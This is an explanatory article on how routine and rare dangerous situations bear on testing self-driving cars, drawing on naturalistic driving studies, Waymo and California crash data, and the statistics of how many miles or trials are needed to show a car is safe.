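# Routine dangerous situations and the testing of self-driving cars

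## The argument and the terms it uses

A self-driving car drives itself within set limits and needs no human driver. This is Level 4 on the scale of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which runs from 0 to 5. A robotaxi is a self-driving car that carries paying passengers. Every self-driving car has an operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which its developer intends it to drive. The car has to handle any danger that arises inside that domain, and engineers disagree about which dangers matter most and where to test for them.

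Suppose a child steps out between two parked cars, a few car lengths ahead of a robotaxi travelling at 25 miles per hour. A given driver may go years without meeting this situation, but across a large city it probably happens every day. Writers on the subject classify it in opposite ways. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail*, a blog post from NATIX, a company that sells driving data, uses a child running out from behind a parked van as an example of the world getting "weird, fast". *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, a 2018 essay by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, includes a child who runs into the road at the last second in its discussion of everyday driving.

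### Three places to test

In tests on public roads, everything the car meets is real, but testers cannot choose when a child appears in front of it. The car may carry a safety driver, a person who takes over when it errs. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, reported in February 2026 that its cars had driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles.

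On a closed track, staff choose and arrange the events. Waymo's *How do we prepare for rare and odd situations on the road* (2015) describes a special team that invented strange situations and ran them on the company's test track, because even a million miles or more of road testing could not be expected to turn up everything.

In simulation, a computer generates the road, the other road users and often the signals that the car's sensors would receive. Closed-loop simulation, in which the car's actions change what happens next, matters most for dangerous encounters. In an August blog post, Waymo (2026) describes an aggressive lane change in which the surrounding traffic reacts if the car brakes or swerves to avoid it. The post also compares tens of billions of simulated miles with the millions that the company's cars drive on the road each week.

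These places overlap. At Mcity, a University of Michigan test facility, researchers drive a real vehicle among virtual background cars. Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, goes further with his co-authors Kane and Black. In an excerpt from one of their papers, *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Safe Autonomy, 2019), they argue that testers who deliberately cause an event on a track are already simulating it, because the event did not arise on its own.

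### Four senses of "edge case"

Most of the confusion in this debate comes from the phrase "edge case". In *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) found no consistent definition of it in the research. At least four are in use.

**Rare per mile.** Here an edge case is a situation with a low encounter rate, the number of times a car meets it per mile driven. The child between parked cars qualifies, even if the child and the street are ordinary, the weather is dry and the car is within the speed limit. But how rare a situation seems depends on how many miles are driven. If it comes up once in 100,000 miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year meets it once a decade. A fleet that covers 4 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's mileage according to the independent website Live in the Future, meets it forty times a week. *Driving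 scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation* (2025) says that judgements of rarity are subjective, and its method measures rarity only against a reference set of known scenarios. This makes the term usable, but whether a situation counts as rare then depends on the reference set.

**Extreme in value.** In older engineering usage, an edge case is a boundary case, where one quantity is at its maximum or minimum, or at the point where the system switches from one behaviour to another. Vater and colleagues, whose definition Rahmani and colleagues quote, require an edge case to be a "boundary case" of one parameter. Low sun is an everyday example. On every clear evening the sun's angle falls to the bottom of its range, and the sun shines straight into the cameras of any car heading west. Because this happens so often, low sun is an edge case in the boundary sense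 but not in the sense of rarity.

Engineers often reserve the term "corner case" for an unusual combination of ordinary things, though many papers use it interchangeably with "edge case". Koopman, Kane and Black's example is an iced-over road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. A developer should expect each of these conditions, and only the combination might be rare. On their account, if the car handles the combination without special design work, it is a corner case but not an edge case.

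Combinations can also be common. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, and any good set of training data includes all three. At the fixed sign, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they intend to, and then go. At the road worker's sign, it should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Road crews do this every working day, so the scene is neither rare nor extreme, but a system that has learned the parts without the context may get it wrong.

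**Under-represented in the training data.** Koopman now recommends this sense of "edge case". A self-driving car's software learns from recorded examples, so a situation can be "objectively common" and still be an edge case if those examples don't cover it. For instance, if the training data come from dry days and wet days, a road drying after rain lies between the two clusters, and the system may arbitrarily treat it as either dry or wet. Damp roads are common in most climates and are not an extreme condition. Koopman's own team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because nobody had trained it in rain or around construction zones.

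Under this definition, the label depends on the particular car and the time, and it can stop applying. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) uses a definition close to Koopman's, under which a situation stops being a corner case as soon as developers add it to the training data. This rule seems too generous because the car may not learn from the added examples, and Koopman warns that retraining can fail.

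He also holds that whenever a self-driving car errs without defective equipment, it has met an edge case. This makes the claim that edge cases cause the failures true by definition. His definition is useful for telling engineers where to look, but it cannot serve as evidence that the failures come from unusual events. Koopman, Kane and Black defined an edge case more narrowly in 2019, as a rare situation that still needs specific design attention, but they still counted something as ordinary as light haze if it made the car's perception fail.

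The encounter rate is how often a situation comes up on the road, and the failure probability is the chance that the car mishandles the situation once it has met it. If "edge case" means a rare situation, the term describes the encounter rate, while in Koopman's sense it is a guess about the failure probability.

### The argument in three steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. Many dangerous situations, such as erratic pedestrians, objects in the road and drivers who break the rules, are routine. Somebody meets them every day.
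2. Testers cannot stage them safely on real roads, because a test that goes wrong may hurt someone.
3. Simulation therefore has to fill the gap.

The best-known argument for taking routine driving situations seriously is Himmelreich's. Writing shortly after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, he criticised the habit of discussing these cars through crash dilemmas, such as whether a car should hit schoolchildren or go over a cliff. He thought crosswalks, turns and intersections raised harder questions, partly because things people do easily, such as judging whether someone at the kerb means to cross, are often hard for machines. The other reason was that a choice that hardly matters when one driver makes it becomes a policy when every car runs the same software. For example, a car moving faster than walking pace cannot avoid every child who runs out at the last second,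 so whoever sets the cars' speed near crosswalks is trading safety against mobility for all of them.

Himmelreich's argument only partly supports the first step, because it is about ethics, and the trolley problem in particular. He did not count dangerous events or compare mundane situations with strange ones that involve no dilemma, such as a sofa on the motorway.

In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks starts from his own street in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He lists refuse trucks blocking a one-way road, a street closed by construction that no map shows, and police officers waving traffic through a red light. He calls all of these "edge cases" but also says they are "very likely to arise". Most of his examples would leave a car stuck or make it a nuisance, and few would injure anyone. They therefore show that awkward situations are common, but not that dangerous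 ones are.

Some in the trade do not call a situation an edge case if it is common. Tech Brew, a trade newsletter, reported in February 2026 that many robotaxi mishaps do not count as edge cases because the circumstances are relatively common, and gave Waymo's trouble around school buses as an example. Koopman describes the same problem but calls it an edge case, and mentions more training on school buses as the obvious remedy.

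The claim about staging has support from people who build or write about test systems. IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Cars Learn About Road Hazards Through Augmented Reality* points out that even on a closed track nobody can guarantee that the car will behave as intended, so a real crash could damage it or hurt people in other vehicles. NVIDIA, which offers a simulator called AlpaSim and so has an interest in the claim, describes the events it recreates as difficult or dangerous to test in the real world. Rahmani and colleagues also consider it impractical to test every situation physically, but their reason is that there are too many situations. That objection doesn't apply to a developer who stages only a few common dangers many times.

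Simulation has the most backers, but its builders usually justify it by the rarity of the events it can reproduce rather than by the danger of staging them. In its August post, Waymo says that finding every edge case on the road is impossible and that simulation lets it test some of the rarest events before its cars meet them. Its February announcement of the Waymo World Model, software that generates simulated camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light), gives a tornado, a lion and an elephant as examples. The announcement mentions that the model can also produce regular, day-to-day driving, but it mainly promotes the model for rare events. The people who stress routine situations are mostly not the people who stress simulation.

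Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) comes closest to joining the two. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving technology, searches its driving records for failures that repeat, such as those involving partly hidden pedestrians. It says it does not look for "black swans", combinations so unusual that they will hardly recur. A second tool generates synthetic versions of each repeated failure in different light, weather and road layouts. The child between parked cars fits that method well, though Mobileye still classes such cases as rare events.

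Simulation can also do more if the situations are routine. Koopman, Kane and Black object that even a perfect simulator would not settle which events to simulate or reduce the miles needed to discover rare ones. This objection is strong for a tornado or a costume nobody imagined, but much weaker for a jaywalker, because ordinary driving has already supplied the example and testers need only vary the speeds, distances and sight lines. So if the first step of the argument fails, the third loses much of its support.

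### The case for rare events

The rival view is that self-driving cars already handle ordinary traffic well, that rare events keep them from wide use, and that "edge case" is the right name for those events. In AutoTrader's *Edge cases are the final frontier for self driving vehicles* (2025), Krzysztof Czarnecki, who leads a self-driving research laboratory at the University of Waterloo, says the technology is 99 per cent of the way there and the difficulty lies in adding "a whole bunch more nines". He is concerned with one-off events, such as a vehicle with a loose wheel or somebody hanging off the back of a bus. Professors Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take much the same position in *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), published on Mobileye's own site. They argue that adding data and computing power is too slow a way to reach very low error on rare, safety-critical scenarios. The "long tail" is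 the very large number of situations that are each rare but together make up a real share of the risk.

There is a good reason for this view, since common problems tend to come to light on their own. Koopman, Kane and Black expected engineers to find even hard combinations during design if they occurred often. If they are right, the failures that remain after years of testing will mostly involve situations that seldom came up in it. Larger fleets would then meet more surprises. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes Waymo's expansion to 15 US cities in this way, with cars that keep meeting situations for which they have no script. The school buses fit this reasoning poorly, because engineers knew about them without millions of miles of testing.

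People who hold the rival view disagree on the remedy. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that collecting edge cases one by one fails because there are always new ones, and that cars need to reason about situations they have not seen, as a newly licensed teenager can. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, told the same newsletter that simulation is even more important because edge cases are unpredictable.

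Koopman agrees with both sides. He writes that safety is "won or lost" on edge cases and expects new ones to keep appearing indefinitely, but his definition also includes a damp road and a yellow raincoat. As he uses the term, a situation can be routine for the people on the street and an edge case for the car, which mostly resolves the disagreement over the name. How often cars meet such situations and how often they mishandle them are still open questions, and a low number for one would not show whether the other is low.

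## Counts of dangerous situations and crashes in ordinary driving

The first step of the argument is a claim about how often dangerous situations occur, so testing it requires a count of those situations and the number of miles over which they were counted. Police files are a poor source because they include only reported crashes. Naturalistic driving studies are a better source, because researchers fit cameras and sensors to volunteers' cars and record whatever happens over months of normal use.

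### Human drivers on camera

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran an early study of this kind, the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, and published the main results in 2006. According to Virginia Tech's fact sheet, 109 main drivers and 132 others who shared the cars took part in Northern Virginia and the Washington area for 12 to 13 months. Each car had five video channels, radar and a lane tracker. The drivers received no special instructions and no experimenter rode with them. They covered about 2 million miles in 42,300 hours.

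Trained staff then replayed the recordings and sorted the events into three classes. A crash was any contact with another vehicle, a fixed object, a pedestrian, a cyclist or an animal, including a wheel touching a kerb. A near-crash required a rapid, severe evasive manoeuvre to avoid a crash, and an incident required a milder one. The staff found 82 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 incidents. The police had reports of only 15 of the crashes.

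This works out to an incident about every 240 miles, a near-crash about every 2,600 miles and a crash about every 24,000 miles. At these rates, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have an incident roughly once a week, a near-crash four or five times a year, and some sort of contact every two years.

A robotaxi fleet drives so many miles that, at human rates, these events would happen minutes or hours apart. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 570,000 a day. The table applies human rates to that distance. It also includes the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), a much larger study in six states. The Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* reports about 35 million miles, 2,705 near-crashes and 1,541 crashes.

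| Study and event | Number recorded | Miles per event | Events per day at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-Car, incidents | 8,295 | 240 | 2,400 |
| 100-Car, near-crashes | 761 | 2,600 | 220 |
| 100-Car, crashes | 82 | 24,000 | 23 |
| SHRP 2, near-crashes | 2,705 | 13,000 | 44 |
| SHRP 2, crashes | 1,541 | 23,000 | 25 |

The two studies nearly agree on crashes but differ by a factor of five on near-crashes. Near-crashes are harder to define than crashes, which involve contact, because someone has to decide how hard a driver must brake or swerve for the event to count. According to *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, the SHRP 2 team ran a dozen trigger algorithms over 5.5 million recorded trips and checked the flagged moments by hand, so reviewers never saw events that set off none of the triggers. The choice of triggers may account for much of the gap, although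 traffic around Washington may also be more hectic than the average across six states. A fleet of Waymo's size driving like the volunteers would have dozens to hundreds of near-crashes a day.

These rates depend on the drivers as well as the roads. Virginia Tech found that the driver's attention had lapsed within the three seconds before the conflict in almost 80 per cent of crashes and 65 per cent of near-crashes. An analysis for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that drivers who had many crashes and near-crashes averaged 1,438 of these events per million miles, while drivers who had few averaged 195. The drivers with many events also braked, accelerated and swerved harder in their normal driving, which suggests that they caused many of these events themselves.

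A self-driving car does not look down at a phone, so it would avoid some of these near-crashes by braking normally. If it avoided every near-crash in which inattention played a part, about 266 of the 761 would remain, or one every 7,500 miles, and the fleet in the table would still have about 76 a day. This adjustment is crude because it probably still counts some near-crashes that drivers caused in other ways, such as by speeding. It also excludes some situations that a robotaxi would have to handle, such as a car ahead stopping suddenly while the driver is looking away.

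The counts also err in the opposite direction. A driver who sees a ball roll into the street and slows down early has met a dangerous situation, but it falls into none of the three classes because the driver never needed an evasive manoeuvre. The near-crash rate is already the rate of encounters with danger multiplied by something like a probability of failure. It therefore undercounts the dangers that people routinely handle early, and those could matter a great deal for a machine that is worse than people at anticipating them.

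Most of what surprised the drivers was ordinary traffic. Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* describes drivers who coped well with typical conditions but had difficulty when another vehicle did something unexpected, such as stopping suddenly or changing lanes. In all 14 crashes with a vehicle ahead, that vehicle had stopped. Inattention contributed to 93 per cent of the crashes in which the volunteer ran into the car in front, and in 86 per cent of them the gap at the start of the event was more than two seconds. These drivers usually had room to stop, so a self-driving system that keeps watching the road should avoid most crashes of this type.

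The 100-Car rates are old and come from one metropolitan area. The researchers recruited volunteers through flyers and newspaper advertisements, had no drivers under 18 and recorded little rural driving. The mileage and hours imply an average speed of about 47 mph, so much of the driving must have been on fast roads, where pedestrians are scarce. The rates are therefore a weak guide to how often a robotaxi on city streets encounters a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

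### Counting rule-breakers

Better counts exist for one kind of rule-breaking, passing a school bus that has stopped to let children on or off. The National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services (NASDPTS) organises a yearly survey in which bus drivers record the illegal passes they see on one day. NASDPTS's *National Stop Arm Violation Count* traces the survey to a resolution of November 2010.

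School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, 'Still Too Many'* reports the latest count. On one day in the 2025–26 school year, 101,334 bus drivers in 39 states and the District of Columbia counted 56,024 illegal passes, more than one for every two drivers. These drivers make up 26.2 per cent of the national total. NASDPTS scaled the count up to about 213,800 passes a day, or more than 38.4 million over a 180-day school year, down from estimates of 39.3 million the year before and 45.2 million the year before that. Nearly 64 per cent of the passes were from the front of the bus.

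The scaling assumes that the other three-quarters of bus drivers see as many illegal passes as the volunteers do. They may not, because participation varied from state to state, and four states (Florida, California, Georgia and Texas) supplied about 60 per cent of the reported passes. A change in the mix of volunteers might also explain part of the apparent decline. Michael Hout, a psychologist at New Mexico State University, objected at a school-transport conference that bus drivers have to count the passes while driving, and that the survey collects no baseline, such as the number of drivers who stopped legally. He recommended supplementing the counts with video cameras.

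Even so, errors of this sort would have to be enormous to make illegal passing a rare event. The unscaled count alone is 56,024 in a day. This is good support for the claim that dangerous rule-breaking is routine, with two reservations. Most of these passes presumably hurt nobody. And the survey gives passes per bus and day, which is not the rate per mile at which a robotaxi would see another driver do it. (Robotaxis have also passed stopped school buses themselves, which is a question of failure probability.)

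Fleet operators hold the best records of red-light running and of pedestrians crossing between junctions. Waymo, which operates the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States, says on its safety page that pedestrians suddenly appearing from behind a parked car and vehicles running red lights are situations that "happen regularly" at its scale. Waymo therefore agrees with the first step of the argument for two of its standard examples. But it gives no rate for either, although its sensors must have recorded thousands of miles of footage for each such event. Virginia Tech's fact sheet does not give separate rates for red-light running, mid-block crossing or objects in the road either.

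California may soon supply some of the missing numbers. *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), describes rules, in force since 28 April 2026, that require manufacturers to report braking events and vehicle mileage. The proposed rules defined a braking event as one that cuts the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) during testing, with or without a safety driver. The DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* has fields for the distance, the closing speed and the type of object that triggered the braking. Examples of object types include another vehicle, a vulnerable road user, an object on the road and no recognised object.

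Dividing the number of such reports by the mileage would give something close to an encounter rate for each kind of object, including debris. However, the proposed braking rule covers testing but not commercial service, where Waymo drives most of its miles. Like the 100-Car classes, the reports also record a response, so they would omit hazards that the car failed to detect or that it avoided by slowing gently.

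### Sorting crashes by type

Counts of crashes are more complete than counts of near-crashes, and they show which situations end badly. The standard American scheme, NHTSA's pre-crash typology, classifies crashes by how the vehicles were moving and what event made the crash imminent. *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019) revised it into 36 scenarios in nine groups: control loss, road departure, animal, pedestrian, cyclist, lane change, opposite direction, rear-end and crossing paths. In an average year, these groups accounted for about 5,020,000 police-reported crashes (89 per cent of the total) and 24,534 fatal crashes (94 per cent).

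A few types of situation account for a large share of crashes. According to Waymo's safety page, rear-end crashes make up about a quarter of all crashes when counted by the striking vehicle. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) chose 14 scenarios, including a car cutting in, to test basic driving competence. Using crash statistics from a county in Michigan, they calculated that these scenarios cover 71.5 per cent of the crashes in their urban operating domain.

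The typology's categories are too broad to show, by themselves, that a short list of everyday situations accounts for nearly all the danger. A driver who hits a stationary car at a traffic light and a driver who hits a car that stopped because a sofa fell off a lorry both go under "rear-end". Rear-end crashes are common, but some of their causes may not be. Somebody who believes in the long tail can therefore accept every figure in the typology and still argue that machines go wrong on the details within each category.

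The roughly 600,000 police-reported crashes a year that fall outside the nine groups do not measure the long tail either, because some of them are ordinary. For example, the full list of scenarios includes backing into another vehicle, which fits none of the nine names.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from about 220 million three months earlier. Phoenix accounts for 92 million, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82 million, Los Angeles for 67 million, Austin for 21 million and Atlanta for 9 million. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 82 per cent fewer with any reported injury.

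The results by crash type are more useful here. This table gives the injury crashes.

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
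| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | −85% |

About 40 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes happen at intersections, where Waymo has avoided almost all such crashes. Waymo's *New Study*, an earlier post about the first 56.7 million miles, also reported a 96 per cent reduction at intersections and attributed much of it to how the cars respond to vehicles that run red lights. This explanation is the company's own, but it is plausible. If it is right, the cars usually handle this routine dangerous situation well.

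Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes but nearly half of Waymo's, which total around 180. So many of the crashes that remain are of a very ordinary type, at least outwardly. Airbag crashes follow the same pattern. Waymo had 12 at intersections, against an expected 241, and 34 front-to-rear, against an expected 57.

At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles comes to one every two or three days. Human drivers covering the same distance would have dozens to hundreds of near-crashes each day. The comparison is loose because a near-crash need not threaten injury, but it suggests that Waymo's cars get through the great majority of dangerous encounters without hurting anyone. This fits the view of Czarnecki and others that ordinary traffic is mostly solved. It also means that a situation can be common on the road but rare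 in the crash record, so crash records alone cannot settle whether routine situations are numerous.

The reliability of the comparison depends on the benchmark, which Waymo chose. The company starts with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It then raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to the police. Reporting habits differ from city to city, so this national figure may be wrong for San Francisco or Phoenix.

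Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74 per cent lower. The figures for airbags and serious injuries are not adjusted this way. Waymo also bases its counts on crash reports it must file with NHTSA, publishes the data for download, and has put its methods through peer review. These are good reasons to believe that the reduction is large, though the exact percentages deserve some doubt.

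The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a sober driver who is paying attention. The company has studied that comparison in simulation but says there is no good figure for how many miles sober, attentive drivers drive. The cities had little or no snow. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to report a statistically meaningful rate for fatal crashes alone.

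An outside count gives some sense of how often minor crashes happen. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) found 648 Waymo crashes of all severities in NHTSA's database, against 116 million matched miles in four metropolitan areas. That is one every 179,000 miles, or about three a day at the fleet's recent mileage. The count doesn't depend on Waymo's choice of which crashes to include, but the mileage comes from the company's own disclosures. Many of the crashes that Waymo reports are trivial. In 41 per cent of the reported crashes that didn't involve a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, the collision changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph.

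### When another driver hits the robotaxi

Crash records combine the self-driving car's mistakes with those of everybody around it. This is clearest in California, where manufacturers have had to file detailed reports on crashes of the cars they test. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, collected 615 of these reports, filed between April 2018 and January 2024. They kept the 322 in which the car was driving itself and exactly two parties were involved, then sorted them into NHTSA's scenarios using software rules backed by manual checks.

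The most common of the 322 crashes were rear-end collisions in which the vehicle in front had stopped, with 105 crashes (32.6 per cent). In another 38 rear-end collisions (11.8 per cent), the following vehicle was making a manoeuvre such as a lane change, and in 35 (10.9 per cent) the leading vehicle was slowing down. Together with two rarer variants, rear-end collisions made up 59 per cent of crashes. Only 12 crashes involved an object, one involved a pedestrian and one involved an animal.

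Li and colleagues found that damage to the self-driving cars was most concentrated at the rear. Typically, another vehicle hit the car from behind while it was stopped at a red light or waiting to turn or merge. Damage was slight in 75.5 per cent of all 322 crashes. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) also found that the most frequent collision in earlier reports, filed between September 2014 and March 2017, was a conventional car hitting the self-driving car from behind. In 60 per cent of cases the relative speed was below 10 mph.

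These crashes are mundane, but they are weak evidence that self-driving cars mishandle mundane situations, because a stationary car at a red light can do very little about the driver behind. Some of the blame may still belong to the self-driving car, particularly when it was slowing down. A car that brakes where a human would have kept going risks being hit from behind, and the reports contain too little about the moments before impact to show how often this happened. In *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data*, however, Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2016) applied the methods of the SHRP 2 study and judged none of Google's early test cars at fault in the crashes that happened while the cars were driving themselves.

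The intersection crashes give more evidence of dangerous behaviour by others. There were only 17, but they did more damage. Li and colleagues examined 15 of them in detail and found that the human driver had run a stop sign in five and a red light in four. Ten of the 15 happened at night, and in about half, parked vehicles had blocked somebody's view. Rule-breaking drivers and parked cars that block the view are both on the standard list of routine dangers, and here they appear in the most serious group of crashes. The sample is tiny, though, and it comes from test cars in one state, some of them now eight years old.

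The same reports once led to a misleading comparison. Favarò and colleagues calculated that a self-driving car drove 42,017 miles between crashes, compared with about 500,000 for a conventional car, and Li and colleagues repeat the figures. But California required manufacturers to report minor contacts that human drivers seldom report. When Virginia Tech's staff counted every contact, including those with kerbs, human drivers had one about every 24,000 miles, so the gap disappears when minor contacts are counted for both.

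### The claim that over 90 per cent of crashes are ordinary

Liu and colleagues write in their introduction that over 90 per cent of autonomous vehicle crashes occur with no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They conclude that testing should not concentrate on rare edge cases. Their source for the figure is Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*.

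Abdel-Aty and Ding compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with some automation with about 35,000 crashes of conventional cars in California. The 90 per cent figure does not appear in the main text of their paper. The closest figures there are the 5 per cent or so of the automated vehicles' crashes that happened at work zones or at the site of an earlier traffic event, such as a spilled load, and the 1.8 per cent that were due to inattention or poor driving. The claim may have come from subtracting both from 100, which leaves about 93.

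The claim is much weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. First, 1,001 of the 2,100 crashes involved driver-assistance systems (Level 2), where a human is still responsible for the driving, so fewer than 1,100 involved self-driving cars. Second, some of the crash records come from California, where the "no unusual conditions" box on the DMV crash form refers only to the roadway. The alternatives are holes, loose material, an obstruction, a construction zone, reduced width, flooding and "other". If someone in a costume ran across a dry, well-kept street, the correct box would still be "no unusual conditions". The form was never meant to separate routine traffic behaviour from bizarre behaviour, so a percentage based on these entries cannot do so.

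A claim that most crashes happen in ordinary conditions would also need to account for the share of miles driven in those conditions. If 90 per cent of crashes happened in ordinary conditions, but those conditions made up 99 per cent of the miles, the crash rate per mile would be about 11 times as high in unusual conditions. A developer who wanted to prevent the most crashes might still start with ordinary conditions, but could not call the unusual ones unimportant.

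Abdel-Aty and Ding's comparison with human drivers may not support the rare-event view once self-driving cars are separated from driver-assistance cars. Of the automated vehicles' crashes, 5 per cent happened at work zones or earlier traffic events, against 1.3 per cent for conventional cars. But the automated vehicles included driver-assistance cars, whose share was about 7.5 points higher than that of self-driving cars, if the paper's "7.48%" means percentage points. In that case the share for self-driving cars alone would be between 1 and 2 per cent, much like that of human drivers.

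The result that best supports the mundane view is about dusk, but it is fragile. Abdel-Aty and Ding matched each of 548 self-driving car crashes with five conventional car crashes at similar places and times, and compared the circumstances. The odds ratio for a self-driving car crash was 5.25 at dawn or dusk, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2.6 to 10.8, and 1.99 for turning. Both circumstances are routine for a car that operates around the clock. These ratios compare the make-up of two sets of crashes, however, and give no rate per mile. In the unmatched data, dawn and dusk accounted for a smaller share of crashes for self-driving cars (3.5 per cent) than for conventional cars (4.9 per cent). Matching by time of day had also already removed much of the difference in light that the dusk ratio is supposed to measure.

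## The statistics of common and rare dangers

Together, the encounter rate and the failure probability determine how often a car crashes. Suppose an engineer sorts everything the car can meet into kinds of situation that do not overlap. Each kind contributes its encounter rate, e, multiplied by its failure probability, p:

crash rate per mile = e₁p₁ + e₂p₂ + e₃p₃ + …

This treats every mishandled situation as a crash, which exaggerates the danger but keeps the arithmetic simple.

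Volunteers in the 100-Car study had an incident every 240 miles. If a self-driving car met a situation that often and mishandled it once in 10,000 times, the situation would cause a crash every 2.4 million miles. A situation that the car met once in a million miles but mishandled half the time would cause a crash every 2 million miles.

If these were the only two dangers, the common kind would make up 99.98 per cent of dangerous encounters, but the rare kind would cause 55 per cent of crashes. It can therefore be true both that dangerous situations happen every day, which is a claim about the rate of encounters (e), and that the danger lies in rare events, which is a claim about the rate of crashes (e × p).

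The sum counts a tap on a bumper and a collision with a child as one crash each, so measuring harm requires multiplying each term by the average harm per crash. The encounter rate also depends partly on how the car drives. If it slows down beside parked vans, fewer children will step out too close for it to stop.

### How many trials each kind needs

Suppose the car mishandles a situation with probability p each time, and one encounter has no influence on the next. The chance that it gets through n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of 30,000 clean encounters is about 5 per cent. A tester who has seen 30,000 clean encounters can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000. For any confidence level C, the number of clean trials needed is

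n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

At 95 per cent confidence and for small p, this is close to 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

For the common situation, the formula gives 29,956 trials, which take about 7.2 million miles at 240 miles each. For the rare situation, five trials without a failure are enough to show that the car fails less than half the time, but meeting the situation five times takes 5 million miles. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about four months for the common situation and under three months for the rare one. A fleet the size of Waymo's would need less than two weeks for either.

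Five clean trials prove very little, however, because the car could still be failing 45 per cent of the time. A fairer comparison holds both situations to the same standard, say one crash per 100 million miles. The failure probability must then be below about 1 in 417,000 in the common situation, which takes 1.25 million clean trials to show, and below 1 in 100 in the rare one, which takes 299. Either way, the car must drive about 300 million miles. Ruling out a failure probability of p takes roughly 3/p clean trials, and a situation that arises e times per mile comes up once every 1/e miles on average, so the test takes about 3/(ep) miles. Since ep is the crash rate that the tester wants to rule out, the mileage does not depend on how common the situation is.

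When testers can create the encounters themselves, they need 299 runs for the rare situation and 1.25 million for the common one. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would meet the common situation about 16,700 times and the rare one only four times, so testers save the most driving by creating the rare one. This is a problem for the argument that routine dangers are the ones that need simulation. However, testers can only create a rare situation that somebody has thought of, and a car that still handles a common one badly will hurt people while it collects its trials on the road.

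Requiring a record with no failures also makes the test hard to pass. A car with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 encounters has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure. A car with a tenth of that failure rate still fails the test about a quarter of the time. If the car fails once, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in all to reach the same conclusion.

The formula also assumes that failures are independent. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, another excerpt from Koopman, Kane and Black's 2019 paper, disputes this assumption. All the cars in a fleet run the same software and share its defects, and unusual events cluster. A flood affects every car in a city at once, and the whole fleet meets costumed pedestrians on Halloween. A thousand encounters on one such night provide much weaker evidence than a thousand spread over a year.

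### Deaths per mile

The formula also works if each mile counts as a trial. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, used it to work out how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are safe. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Koopman compares the odds of dying on any given mile to the odds of winning the Powerball grand prize with three tickets.

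Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. When this figure was published, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

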